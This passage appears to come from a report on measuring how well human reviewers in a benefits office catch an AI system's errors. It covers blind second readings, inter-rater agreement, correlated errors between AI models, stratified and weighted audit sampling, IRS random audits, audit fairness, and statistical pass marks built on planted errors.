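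Seeing the AI system's answer leads reviewers to make 1,680 more right decisions a month and to approve 120 more of its errors. If all 40 reviewers approved everything without opening a payslip, they would get 400 decisions a month wrong, whereas people working without the AI system would get at least 1,760 wrong.

This is a good argument for using the AI system, but not for approving its output unread. Reviewers who approve everything add nothing to the system's accuracy, so the office could drop the review and save their salaries. The office therefore needs to know whether its reviewers defer selectively. In the table, seeing the AI system's answer removes all of the disagreement when the system is right, but only 30 of the 80 points of disagreement when it is wrong. Reviewers who copied every answer would remove all of the disagreement in both columns.

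The auditor still can't tell from the numbers whether an individual reviewer worked out the award before deferring to the system or deferred without looking at the case. To find out, the auditor needs the log of opened documents or a debrief.

Evidence on deference is mixed. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 sets of mammograms in north-east Scotland, where the second reader could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did, as they would if they were deferring sensibly. Pairs who agreed more did not find fewer cancers. However, the records did not show which second readers had looked at the first opinion, and the study had no data on cancers found between screenings.

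Deference was harder to justify in Wisconsin, where seeing the recommendation did not change the judge's error rate, and the formula alone was worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. Nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released on a signature, a problem that a benefits office mostly avoids. Because the judge saw the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate the difference between the error rates with and without it, but not either rate by itself.

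### When experts disagree

A blind reader who disagrees with the AI may be wrong, or the case may have no clear answer. Brady describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with 26% of other people's reports and 32% of their own.

The benefits office therefore needs to know how often two blind readers agree with each other. If they agree on only 90% of files, and the AI system also agrees with them on 90%, it matches them as often as a colleague would, and it would be a mistake to treat the remaining 10% as AI errors.

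Researchers often report such agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two caseworkers judge the same files without seeing the AI system's recommendations. Each disagrees with the AI in 10% of files, and they agree with each other in 90%. By chance alone, both would agree with the AI in 81% of files and both would disagree with it in 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.44.

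Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, matters most when errors are rare. If two caseworkers each object to 1% of files but never to the same ones, they agree 98% of the time and have a kappa of about −0.01. Among the 81 pairs of mammogram readers that de Vries and colleagues studied, kappa averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. But a high kappa between a reviewer and the AI system would not be reassuring, because a reviewer who copied the AI's decisions would also have a high kappa.

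Adjudicators also disagree. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) cites a study in which specialists rated 25 scans with apparently serious discrepancies and agreed only slightly (kappa 0.11 to 0.20). O'Keeffe and colleagues conclude that a single adjudicator is probably not good enough and recommend a committee.

#### Estimating error rates without a right answer

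Some statistical methods are designed to work without adjudicators. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when several people have judged the same cases. The method starts with a rough estimate of the right answers, such as the majority view, and scores each observer against it. It then gives the more accurate observers more weight, revises the answers, and repeats until the results barely change.

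Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two observers can be enough if they judge two groups of cases with different shares of errors. Each observer has two unknown rates, one for missed errors and one for false alarms, and each group has an unknown share of errors, for a total of six unknowns. Two observers can give four combinations of verdicts, so each group yields three independent proportions. The two groups together yield six proportions, enough to solve for the six unknowns.

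Statisticians call these latent-class models because the true class of each case, here whether the AI system was right or wrong, is hidden. The benefits office could apply Hui and Walter's method to two blind readers by splitting the claims into those from people with one employer and those from people with several. But the method assumes that each reader is equally accurate in both groups, and readers would probably do worse on claims from people with several employers.

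Both methods in their basic form also assume that observers' mistakes are independent given the true answer, but a badly scanned payslip can fool everyone. For example, two blind readers might review files containing 400 AI errors and each find 200, with no false alarms. If their successes are unrelated, they find 100 of the same errors, and 200 × 200 ÷ 100 gives the correct total of 400.

If half of the errors are easy and half are hard, each reader might find 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each would still find 200 errors, but they would have 164 in common. The estimated total would fall to 244, and the office would conclude that each reader catches 82% of errors when the real figure is 50%.

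The reviewer and the AI system are an even worse pair of observers, because the reviewer has seen the AI system's answer. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014), a systematic review of medical research, found that studies using these models often gave too little information about model fit, and too little outside evidence, for readers to judge whether the results were valid. The benefits office could use such a model to extend an adjudicated sample, but should not rely on it alone.

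### Double reading in radiology

Breast screening is the largest precedent for blind second opinions. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two people independently read each of 99,013 screening mammograms. The first reader's recalls for further tests led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second reader recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 were recalled on a false alarm. The first reader therefore caught at most 88% of the cancers present.

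Cooper and colleagues compared blind and non-blind second readings of mammograms for 1,119,191 women in England. The two readers disagreed in 3.57% of cases when the second was blind and 3.37% when not. The difference is small because most mammograms are plainly normal. When the first reader had recalled the woman, they disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the second reader was blind and 33.0% if not. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader was about equally likely to do so either way. Second readers therefore seem to have been influenced by the first reader's decision only when it was a recall.

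The comparison was not randomized, and most screening centres used only one of the two methods. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, even though they had no second opinion to copy, so the centres may have differed in other ways. Blind reading was associated with slightly fewer false alarms and no clear change in the number of cancers found.

In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review scheme, by contrast, a radiologist reading a patient's new scan also looks at an earlier scan and its report, then scores the report from 1 (agreement) to 4 (the most serious disagreement). O’Keeffe and colleagues had software pick earlier scans at random in a group of Canadian clinics. Reviewers disagreed with 0.7% of 1,705 reports and seriously disagreed with 0.6%. A larger programme described in *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology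 peer review quality assurance program* had nearly the same results.

| Second reading | First opinion visible? | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| RADPEER scoring, 1,705 scans (O’Keeffe and colleagues) | Yes | 0.7% |
| RADPEER scoring, 29,044 scans (larger programme) | Yes | 0.69% |
| Earlier studies with RADPEER scoring | Yes | 2.9–4.4% |
| English mammograms (Cooper and colleagues) | Yes | 3.37% |
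| English mammograms (Cooper and colleagues) | No | 3.57% |
| 60 CT scans, major disagreements only (Brady) | No | 26–32% |

Some reviewers who see the earlier report probably go easy on colleagues. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* warns of bias when, for example, the auditor is a subordinate of the person under review. O'Keeffe and colleagues also mention evidence that radiologists gave a score of 1 to reports they had criticized in their comments. Still, the first and last rows don't establish that reviewers who see the earlier report miss nearly everything.

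But blinding can't explain most of the gap. The Canadian clinics reviewed no CT scans, which are more complex and produce more disagreement. Research studies also tend to include more abnormal scans and record more kinds of finding. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, a systematic review, reports that a second reader who was not blind still disagreed with 17% of abdominal CT readings, although only 3% of patients had their treatment changed. The English mammograms are the fairest comparison in the table because the task was the same in both rows, and the difference between those rows was small.

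A benefits office that wants to know how much earlier approvals sway its auditors should therefore run its own comparison. It could randomly split one sample of files in two, hide the earlier answers in one half, and count errors the same way in both.

### Using another AI model as the second reader

A second AI model could read all 20,000 files overnight, and the office can keep it blind by not giving it the first system's answer. The office can't use it to calculate excess agreement, because that requires knowing what people would decide unaided. It might still find errors that reviewers missed, if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first system.

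AI models share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. In a separate group of ten weaker judges (five models, each with two styles of instruction), the correlation was only 0.21, yet the ten provided about as much independent evidence as 3.5 judges would:

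effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models err together, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors (a different *ρ* from Ghanem's ratio for planted errors):

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

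If the benefits office's AI system and a second model were each wrong in 2% of files and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only eight files a month. If their errors instead had a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong in about 228, more than half of the first system's 400 errors. The second model would still expose some of these by giving a different wrong award, but it would give the same wrong award in the rest.

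Buying the second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between models from one company (0.40). Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on false statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one technique, pairing different model families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another technique, that share rose slightly.

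Agreement between two AI models is weak evidence that an award is right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with each other more than with human graders. Disagreement is more useful because at least one model must be wrong, and an adjudicator can check the file.

Litvak's test gives some idea of what a second model might find. The AI systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, but the best one alone caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Using several models can therefore help even when their errors overlap. But a second model in the benefits office would have to find another model's own mistakes, and it is more likely to share those than planted errors.

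Litvak also did not measure false positives. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the comments that matched no planted error were justified. The benefits office would need to know the false-positive rate before using such a system. If a second model caught 71% of the 400 errors and wrongly objected to 1% of the correct recommendations, it would take adjudicators 144 hours a month to sort the 284 real errors from the 196 false alarms. If it wrongly objected to 5%, there would be 980 false alarms and the work would take 379 hours.

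## Choosing which decisions to audit

At 18 minutes a file, an auditor with 240 hours a month can re-review 800 of the benefits office's 19,800 approvals. The auditor should pick the most suspicious files if the goal is to correct as many wrong awards as possible. Estimating the error rate among all approvals instead requires selecting files at random, with a known chance of selection for each file.

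Suppose the AI system gives each recommendation a confidence score, and 90% of the approvals have a high one. Unknown to the office, 0.5% of the high-confidence approvals and 5.5% of the low-confidence ones are wrong. That makes 198 missed errors, about as many as in case B. If the auditor drew all 800 files at random, the sample would contain about eight errors. Drawing them all from the low-confidence group would raise that to about 44, but the office would learn nothing about the high-confidence group, which contains 89 of the 198 errors.

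The auditor can instead draw 400 files at random from each group:

| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 17,820 | 1,980 | 19,800 |
| Audited | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Chance of selection | 2.2% | 20.2% | |
| Errors found | 2 | 22 | 24 |
| Approvals each audited file stands for | 44.55 | 4.95 | |
| Estimated errors | 89 | 109 | 198 |

The raw share of errors in the audit is 24 out of 800, or 3%, which is three times too high because half of the audited files came from the worst tenth of the approvals. To correct for this, the auditor counts each error in inverse proportion to the chance of finding it:

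estimated missed errors = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over all the errors found

In this example, the estimated total is 2 × 44.55 + 22 × 4.95 = 198 errors, or 1% of approvals. Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The estimate is about as precise as one from 800 files drawn at random, and the auditor finds three times as many errors as that random sample would be expected to contain.

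The confidence score doesn't have to be good for this to work, because the weights depend only on how the auditor drew the files. If the score were useless, the auditor would find fewer errors, but the estimate would still be right on average.

However, every file must have some chance of selection. If the auditor never looked at high-confidence files, the formula would count no errors there, and the office would report 109 missed errors instead of 198. The office also wouldn't notice if the AI system began making confident mistakes, such as reading a clearly printed holiday payment as a monthly wage.

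Giving some files a very small chance of selection is nearly as bad as giving them none. If the auditor drew only 40 high-confidence files a month, each error found among them would count as 446 errors in the estimate. In about four months out of five, the auditor would find none, and the estimate would be around 109. In the other months, it would be 555 or more.

### Random audits at the IRS

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), runs targeted and random audits as separate programmes. In its ordinary, or operational, audits, examiners mainly check returns that look wrong and concentrate on specific issues. In its research audits, they check a random sample of returns almost line by line (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*).

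The research audits recover much less money per audit than operational audits do, and many of them burden people who have done nothing wrong. The IRS keeps doing them partly because it needs their results to train the Discriminant Function (DIF), a formula that scores returns on how likely an audit is to change the tax significantly. Returns with high scores are more likely to get an operational audit.

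The IRS does not train DIF on its operational audits. Those audits mostly cover returns that already looked suspicious, so they contain little evidence about errors in returns that look innocent. A benefits office that trained a risk score only on the files its auditors had found suspicious would have the same problem.

The IRS ran random audits in the 1980s as the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, then went without them for a long time. In 2002 it was still relying on a measurement of 1988 returns, according to *New Compliance Research Effort* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO reported that the IRS had become concerned that it was getting worse at targeting audits, which could mean more unnecessary audits of compliant taxpayers. Random audits therefore inconvenience some honest people partly to spare others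 from unnecessary audits.

The replacement, the National Research Program, began with about 45,000 returns for the 2001 tax year. The IRS groups returns by characteristics such as income, self-employment and tax credits claimed, then selects returns at random from each group. It uses the results to update its audit selection models and to estimate wrongly paid tax credits and the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time.

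According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS sampled between 12,500 and 14,200 returns a year for 2006 to 2015, but only 4,000 for 2021. Officials attributed the cut to declining resources and expected to keep the sample at that size.

To get more out of the smaller sample, the IRS now uses AI models to predict which returns are likely to be wrong and by how much. It draws 1,500 returns at random from the whole population, using groups designed to pick up new kinds of error. It then adds 2,500 returns chosen because an audit would probably change the tax a lot. The benefits office could split its audits in a similar way, as long as it doesn't treat the cases chosen by prediction as a random sample.

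#### Problems with smaller and slower samples

A sample that is adequate for the whole population can be too small for part of it. The IRS's sample once included more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, but the redesigned sample has fewer than 500. The estimates were imprecise even before the redesign fully took effect. For the 2023 fiscal year, the federal payment-accuracy page *Internal Revenue Service - Earned Income Tax Credit* gives an error rate of 33.5%, with a margin of about six points either way. Of the $65 billion paid, about $18 billion to $26 billion could have been paid in error.

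IRS officials hope to fill the gaps with data from operational audits. These data could help, but they would bring back the bias that random selection avoids unless the IRS can adjust for how it chose those returns.

GAO also criticized the IRS for adopting the AI selection models before it had fully documented or evaluated them. The finalized documents didn't contain enough information for an analyst to rerun the models. GAO later reported that, by August 2025, the IRS had completed most of the missing documentation, but its work on a validation process was on hold. The benefits office should save each file's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because the auditor needs it to calculate the weights.

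The estimates also arrive late. The IRS published its tax gap estimate for 2014–2016 in October 2022. Holtzblatt (2026) told Congress in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* that new tax deductions for tips and overtime will expire at the end of 2028, before reliable data exist on how accurately people claimed them. More recent tax gap figures are projections that still rely on the 2014–2016 audits, and an update due in autumn 2025 was delayed, according to Johnson in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. An office that changes its AI model every few months would need results much faster.

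### Correcting for what auditors miss

Auditors can still overlook errors when cases are selected at random. The IRS estimates that even in its research audits, examiners miss nearly half of individuals' underreporting. It gets this figure from detection-controlled estimation, a statistical method that tries to separate how much people hide from how much examiners find.

Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied the method to random audits of 1982 and 1985 returns. His model has two equations. The first predicts how much income a taxpayer hid, using characteristics such as income, age and type of business. The second predicts what fraction of it the examiner found, using the complexity of the return, the examiner's grade and, for examiners with enough cases, the examiner's identity. The audit records contain only the product of the two:

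evasion found = evasion × fraction detected

If an examiner finds nothing, either the taxpayer was honest or the examiner missed everything:

P(nothing found) = P(no evasion) + P(evasion) × P(examiner detects none of it)

Estimating both equations together then gives the values that make the actual audit results most likely. Differences between examiners are important evidence of how much income they miss. If two examiners get similar returns and one regularly finds twice as much hidden income, the other is probably missing at least half of it.

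Feinstein estimated individual detection rates for the 43 examiners in each year who had audited at least 15 returns in his sample. The average examiner detected about 50% of the evasion. For 1985, he concluded that taxpayers had hidden $1.96 for every dollar examiners found, with a 90% confidence interval of about $1.47 to $2.45.

The IRS now uses the method to estimate what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found. For 2014–2016, this raised the estimated tax gap due to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so almost half of the final estimate is tax that no examiner found. For sole proprietors, the estimate rose from $34 billion to $80 billion.

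That would be acceptable if the method were reliable, but nobody knows whether its figure is too high or too low. Comparing examiners can't reveal errors that all of them miss, so the figure may be too low. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the usual research examiners generally spotted different potential problems in the same returns. An examiner who sees evasion where there is none can make the figure too high, because the method may treat the false finding as something the others missed. Feinstein's model assumes that this never happens, and he warned that his absolute detection rates should be treated with caution.

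The benefits office would have even more trouble using this method, because wrong approvals are rare. Suppose ten equally thorough auditors each re-review 400 approvals, of which 1% are wrong. They would find four errors each on average, but the luckiest would probably find seven or more. An office that took the luckiest auditor as its standard would then raise its estimate by at least 75%, even though the estimate needed no correction.

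The office can check its audit method by giving the same file to two auditors, whereas IRS officials told GAO that they can't audit the same taxpayer twice for this purpose. It can also use any wrong approvals it plants in the audit sample to measure what share of errors auditors catch. If they catch 80% of the planted errors, and these are as hard to find as real ones, the office can divide its estimate of 198 missed errors by 0.8, which gives about 248.

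### Targeting errors without losing the estimate

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether a single set of audits could both recover a lot of tax and give an unbiased estimate of underreporting. They ran a simulation using the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they already knew what an audit of each return would find. For each year, a selection method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and the researchers fed the results back into it a year later.

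The "greedy" method always chose the returns with the largest predicted underpayment. Another method was mostly greedy but chose some returns at random. Both used a predictive model to estimate underreporting in the returns they had not audited.

The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, groups returns by predicted underpayment. It is more likely to pick returns from the high-risk groups, but it picks at random within each group, so it can use inverse-probability weights. The auditor can adjust how strongly the method favours risky returns and set a minimum chance of selection for each group.

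| Method | Tax recovered | Average bias of estimate | Spread of estimates (standard deviation) | Audits with under $200 to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly greedy, some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest recovery | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
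| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less variable | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling recovered more than three times as much as random audits and almost as much as the greedy method, and its estimates had practically no bias. But they varied so much that, if we combine bias and spread, a single estimate from the greedy method would typically be closer to the truth, and one from the mostly greedy method closer still.

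Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider estimates that aren't guaranteed to be unbiased unacceptable for many public purposes. One good reason is that averaging over time reduces chance errors but not bias. If the benefits office averaged 12 independent monthly estimates, each with a spread of 24.5%, the average would have a spread of about 7%. A bias of 16% would remain, and the office would need a random sample to discover it.

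An office that only wants an early warning might reasonably accept some bias in exchange for steadier figures, but an office that publishes an error rate, or uses it to decide whether human review is working, should not. For most offices, drawing files at random from two or three risk groups, as in the 800-file example, is simpler than either method and easier to explain to a reviewer.

### Who gets audited

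Risk-based selection can also distribute audits unfairly. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it did not know anyone's race when it selected returns. They give a range because they did not know taxpayers' race either. Their data covered more than 148 million returns and about 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year (Stanford HAI, 2023).

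Much of the disparity arose among people claiming the EITC. Elzayn and colleagues attribute it largely to a policy decision to look for overclaimed credits before other kinds of underreporting. If the IRS had audited the same number of EITC claimants but selected them by total underreported tax, a smaller share of the people it audited would have been Black, and it would have detected more underreporting. The average audit would have cost more because more audits would have involved business income.

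The IRS has since cut its audits of refundable credits, which can pay out more than a person owes in tax. TIGTA's *Assessment of Fiscal Year 2024 Compliance With Improper Payment Reporting Requirements* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, says the IRS did this because most people who claim the credits have low incomes and it had historically audited them disproportionately. But the law also sets a goal of reducing the error rate for these credits to below 10%, and the EITC's was 27%. The report notes that reducing the rates would require more audits.

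In the benefits office, an audit examines the reviewer's work, but it can also affect claimants, who may have to repay any overpayment it finds. If the office selects files by predicted overpayment, and those files mostly belong to people with irregular shifts, these people will repay errors that the office never looks for in other claims. Underpayments will also go uncorrected. The office should look for both overpayments and underpayments, and check how often it audits each group of claimants.

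Selection can also be unfair to reviewers. In the 800-file example, a low-confidence approval is nine times as likely to be audited as a high-confidence one. A reviewer who handles mostly low-confidence files will therefore have far more recorded errors than an equally careful colleague. Weighting the results corrects for the extra audits but not for the harder files, so the office should compare reviewers on files of similar difficulty.

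### How to divide the files

The auditor should group files into strata by any characteristic that is likely to affect the error rate or for which the office needs separate results. Approvals and overrides need separate samples, as in any re-review. Each reviewer's files should also form a stratum, since a purely random draw could leave some of the 40 reviewers with few audited files.

AI confidence is useful if low-confidence files contain more errors. Time of shift could matter because a reviewer who is careful in the morning may be approving files unread by late afternoon, and an auditor who samples only the morning's work would miss this.

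Small groups of claimants may need extra audits. Suppose 2% of approvals involve a claimant who needed an interpreter. A random draw of 800 approvals would include about 16 of them. Even if 5% of these approvals were wrong, five times the overall rate, the auditor would expect to find less than one error among the 16.

The office can't stratify by every characteristic at once. Combining 40 reviewers, approvals and overrides, two levels of confidence, two halves of the shift and two groups of claimants would create 640 strata, and 800 audits would barely cover one file in each. Dividing the approvals only by reviewer and confidence would be better, because it gives 80 strata with an average of ten audits each. The auditor can record the time of shift for every sampled file and compare the weighted error rates between the two halves afterwards.

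A separate draw can then add 100 of the 396 approvals that involved an interpreter. Because these files can be selected in either draw, their weights have to reflect both chances. A high-confidence file with a 2.2% chance in the main draw and a 25.3% chance in the extra one has a combined chance of 1 − (0.978 × 0.747), or about 27%, so an error in it counts as about 3.7 errors.

The auditor will also want to look at some files for a specific reason, such as a six-page claim that a reviewer approved in twenty seconds. If the office decides in advance to audit every such file, each has a 100% chance of selection, and any error in it counts once in the estimate. If the auditor picks files on a hunch, their chance of selection is unknown, so the office should correct any errors in them but leave those extra audits out of the estimate.

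## How many audits it takes to judge a reviewer

In case B, where the AI system is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors, each reviewer in the benefits office gets about ten wrong recommendations a month. A typical reviewer rejects five of them and approves the other five, along with 490 correct recommendations. If the auditor re-reviews 25 of these 495 approvals, the sample will contain an average of 25 × 5 ÷ 495, or about 0.25, missed errors. It will contain none in 77% of months.

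A clean result is therefore almost no evidence of careful review. A reviewer who approved all 500 files unread would get a clean result in 60% of months, and one who caught nine errors out of ten would get it in 95%. Re-reviewing all 495 approvals would take about 149 hours, nearly as long as the reviewer spent on them, and would still leave the reviewer's long-run catch rate uncertain. Catching five errors out of ten is consistent with a rate from 24% to 76%.

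The same samples are much more useful for judging the office as a whole. Twenty-five approvals from each of the 40 reviewers make 1,000, which take 300 hours to re-review. They should contain about ten errors. Finding ten would imply about 198 errors among all 19,800 approvals, with a 95% confidence interval of 108 to 362. If all 200 overrides were real catches, the office's catch rate would be between 36% and 65%. That rules out cases A and C, but the office still wouldn't know which reviewers missed the most.

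### Clean scores and confidence intervals

A simple rule shows how little a clean sample proves. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons who were reporting new operations with no serious injuries. If a share *r* of approvals is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen approvals are all correct is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

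(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch credits to the statistician Hanley. After 25 clean approvals, up to 12% of the reviewer's approvals could still be wrong, which is worse than the 9% in case C. To be confident that the figure is below 1%, the auditor would need 300 clean approvals and 90 hours. By the same rule, a reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still have a long-run miss rate of 15%, or 14% by the exact calculation.

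When the reviewer has missed some errors, the auditor needs a confidence interval. The usual textbook formula is:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ *n*)

For a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors, this formula gives an interval of 77% to 103%, though a catch rate cannot exceed 100%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the formula can also fail in large samples when the true rate is low, as the share of wrong approvals usually is. When the true rate is 0.5%, the formula's 95% intervals contain it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

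For 40 observations or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) found that with 20 observations, Wilson's 95% intervals contained the true rate 95.3% of the time on average, compared with 85.1% for the textbook formula. The Wilson interval for 18 catches out of 20 is 70% to 97%. An auditor without statistical software can approximate it by adding two imaginary catches and two imaginary misses, then using the textbook formula. The result is 68% to 98%.

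### Choosing a pass mark

Planted errors make it easier to judge individuals. Suppose the office plants five errors per reviewer each month for four months, and flags anyone who catches 15 or fewer of the 20 for a closer look. If each planted error is an independent test, then by the binomial distribution, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 90% has a 4.3% chance of being flagged, and a reviewer with a rate of 50% has a 99% chance.

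The rule works badly for reviewers in between. It would flag a reviewer with a catch rate of 75% only about 59% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. The office needs to plant more errors to fix this, because raising the pass mark would flag more good reviewers and lowering it would miss more poor ones.

Factories and public health agencies use the same arithmetic in lot quality assurance sampling, where an inspector accepts or rejects a whole batch after checking a few items. According to *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, the designer chooses an error rate that is clearly acceptable, one that is clearly unacceptable, and the tolerable risk of a wrong verdict at each. These four numbers determine the sample size and the pass mark. In *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi*, for example, supervisors wanted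 to distinguish HIV clinics whose records were at least 95% accurate from those whose records were 85% accurate or worse. With risks of 10% and 5%, they needed to check 76 treatment cards per clinic.

For the benefits office, about 50 planted errors per reviewer would separate a catch rate of 90% from one of 75% reasonably well:

| True catch rate | Chance of a flag: 15 or fewer caught out of 20 | Chance of a flag: 41 or fewer caught out of 50 |
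|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 37% | 69% |
| 75% | 59% | 91% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Statisticians plot these chances as an operating characteristic curve, which *Multiple Category-Lot Quality Assurance Sampling* calls a succinct summary of any such test. The office should calculate this curve before it plants any errors. At five planted errors a month, the better test takes ten months.

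### Testing many reviewers at once

With a 4.3% risk of a false flag per reviewer, an agency that tested 200 good reviewers, each with a catch rate of 90%, would wrongly flag about nine of them. If it tested 40, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one would be 83%.

The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of people tested. To keep the chance of any false flag among 40 good reviewers below 5%, each reviewer's risk has to be below 0.125%. The office could then flag only reviewers who caught 12 or fewer out of 20, but the chance of flagging a reviewer with a 75% catch rate would fall from 59% to 10%.

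A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor ranks reviewers from worst to best and calculates, for each one, the chance that a good reviewer would score that badly. With 40 reviewers and a 5% limit, the threshold for this chance is 0.125% for the worst score, 0.25% for the second worst, and so on. The auditor finds the last reviewer in the ranking who meets the threshold for their rank, then flags that reviewer and everyone ranked worse. If ten reviewers each missed six or more planted errors, the office could flag all ten, although the Bonferroni correction requires eight misses.

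The choice of method can change the result considerably. *Identifying unusual performance in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units* compared death rates after adjusting for how ill the patients were. With no correction for the number of units, nine had unusually high death rates and six had unusually low ones. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% left seven, all with high death rates.

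*Benchmarking survival outcomes* explains that the uncorrected limits are valid for someone interested in one particular hospital, but searching all hospitals for bad ones requires the correction. So an auditor who tests a single reviewer because of a claimant's complaint can use the ordinary pass mark, provided the complaint came before the score.

The office could also give everyone it flags another 20 planted errors. Only about 0.2% of good reviewers would fail both rounds, or fewer than one in the agency of 200, compared with 99% of reviewers who catch 50% of errors. But only about a third of reviewers who catch 75% would fail both.

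### Checking the scores as they come in

A manager who gets new scores every month will be tempted to check each time whether a reviewer has failed. Each extra check raises the risk of flagging a good reviewer by chance. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated tossing a fair coin up to 200 times and testing it for bias at five points along the way. A test with a nominal 5% false alarm rate wrongly found bias 16.5% of the time.

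St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in 2000 amid concern about recent deaths. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, applied seven tests to all 371 transplants in the programme. An ordinary 5% test of whether the death rate differed from the 15% benchmark, repeated after every operation, would have had a false alarm rate of 17%. Such a test is certain to produce a false alarm if it is repeated indefinitely. Poloniecki and colleagues warn that nobody can calculate the false alarm rate when people choose the test only after seeing bad results. The same problem arises when a manager notices that a reviewer has three misses in a row and only then decides that three in a row is a failure.

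The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows for repeated checks. The office chooses a good catch rate and a poor one, say 90% and 75%, and after each planted error it updates a ratio showing how much better the poor rate explains the results:

ratio = (0.25 ÷ 0.10)^misses × (0.75 ÷ 0.90)^catches

Each miss multiplies the ratio by 2.5, and each catch multiplies it by about 0.83. If the office accepts a 5% risk of flagging a good reviewer and a 10% risk of clearing a poor one, it flags a reviewer when the ratio reaches 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. It clears the reviewer when the ratio falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105. The office would therefore flag a reviewer who misses four of the first eight planted errors and clear one who catches all of the first 13. For reviewers at either of the two rates, the test takes about 30 planted errors on average, compared with 50 for the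 fixed test. For a reviewer who catches about 83% of planted errors, it would take about 45 on average.

Wald's test works only if the office follows the stopping rule. Newer methods, called anytime-valid, let the auditor stop or continue at any point for any reason. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), the basic version is Wald's test without the lower limit. The office flags a reviewer if the ratio ever reaches 20, which keeps the total risk of a false flag at or below 5% however long the testing continues. Anytime-valid methods have less power to detect real problems than the best test designed for a fixed sample size, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) points out.

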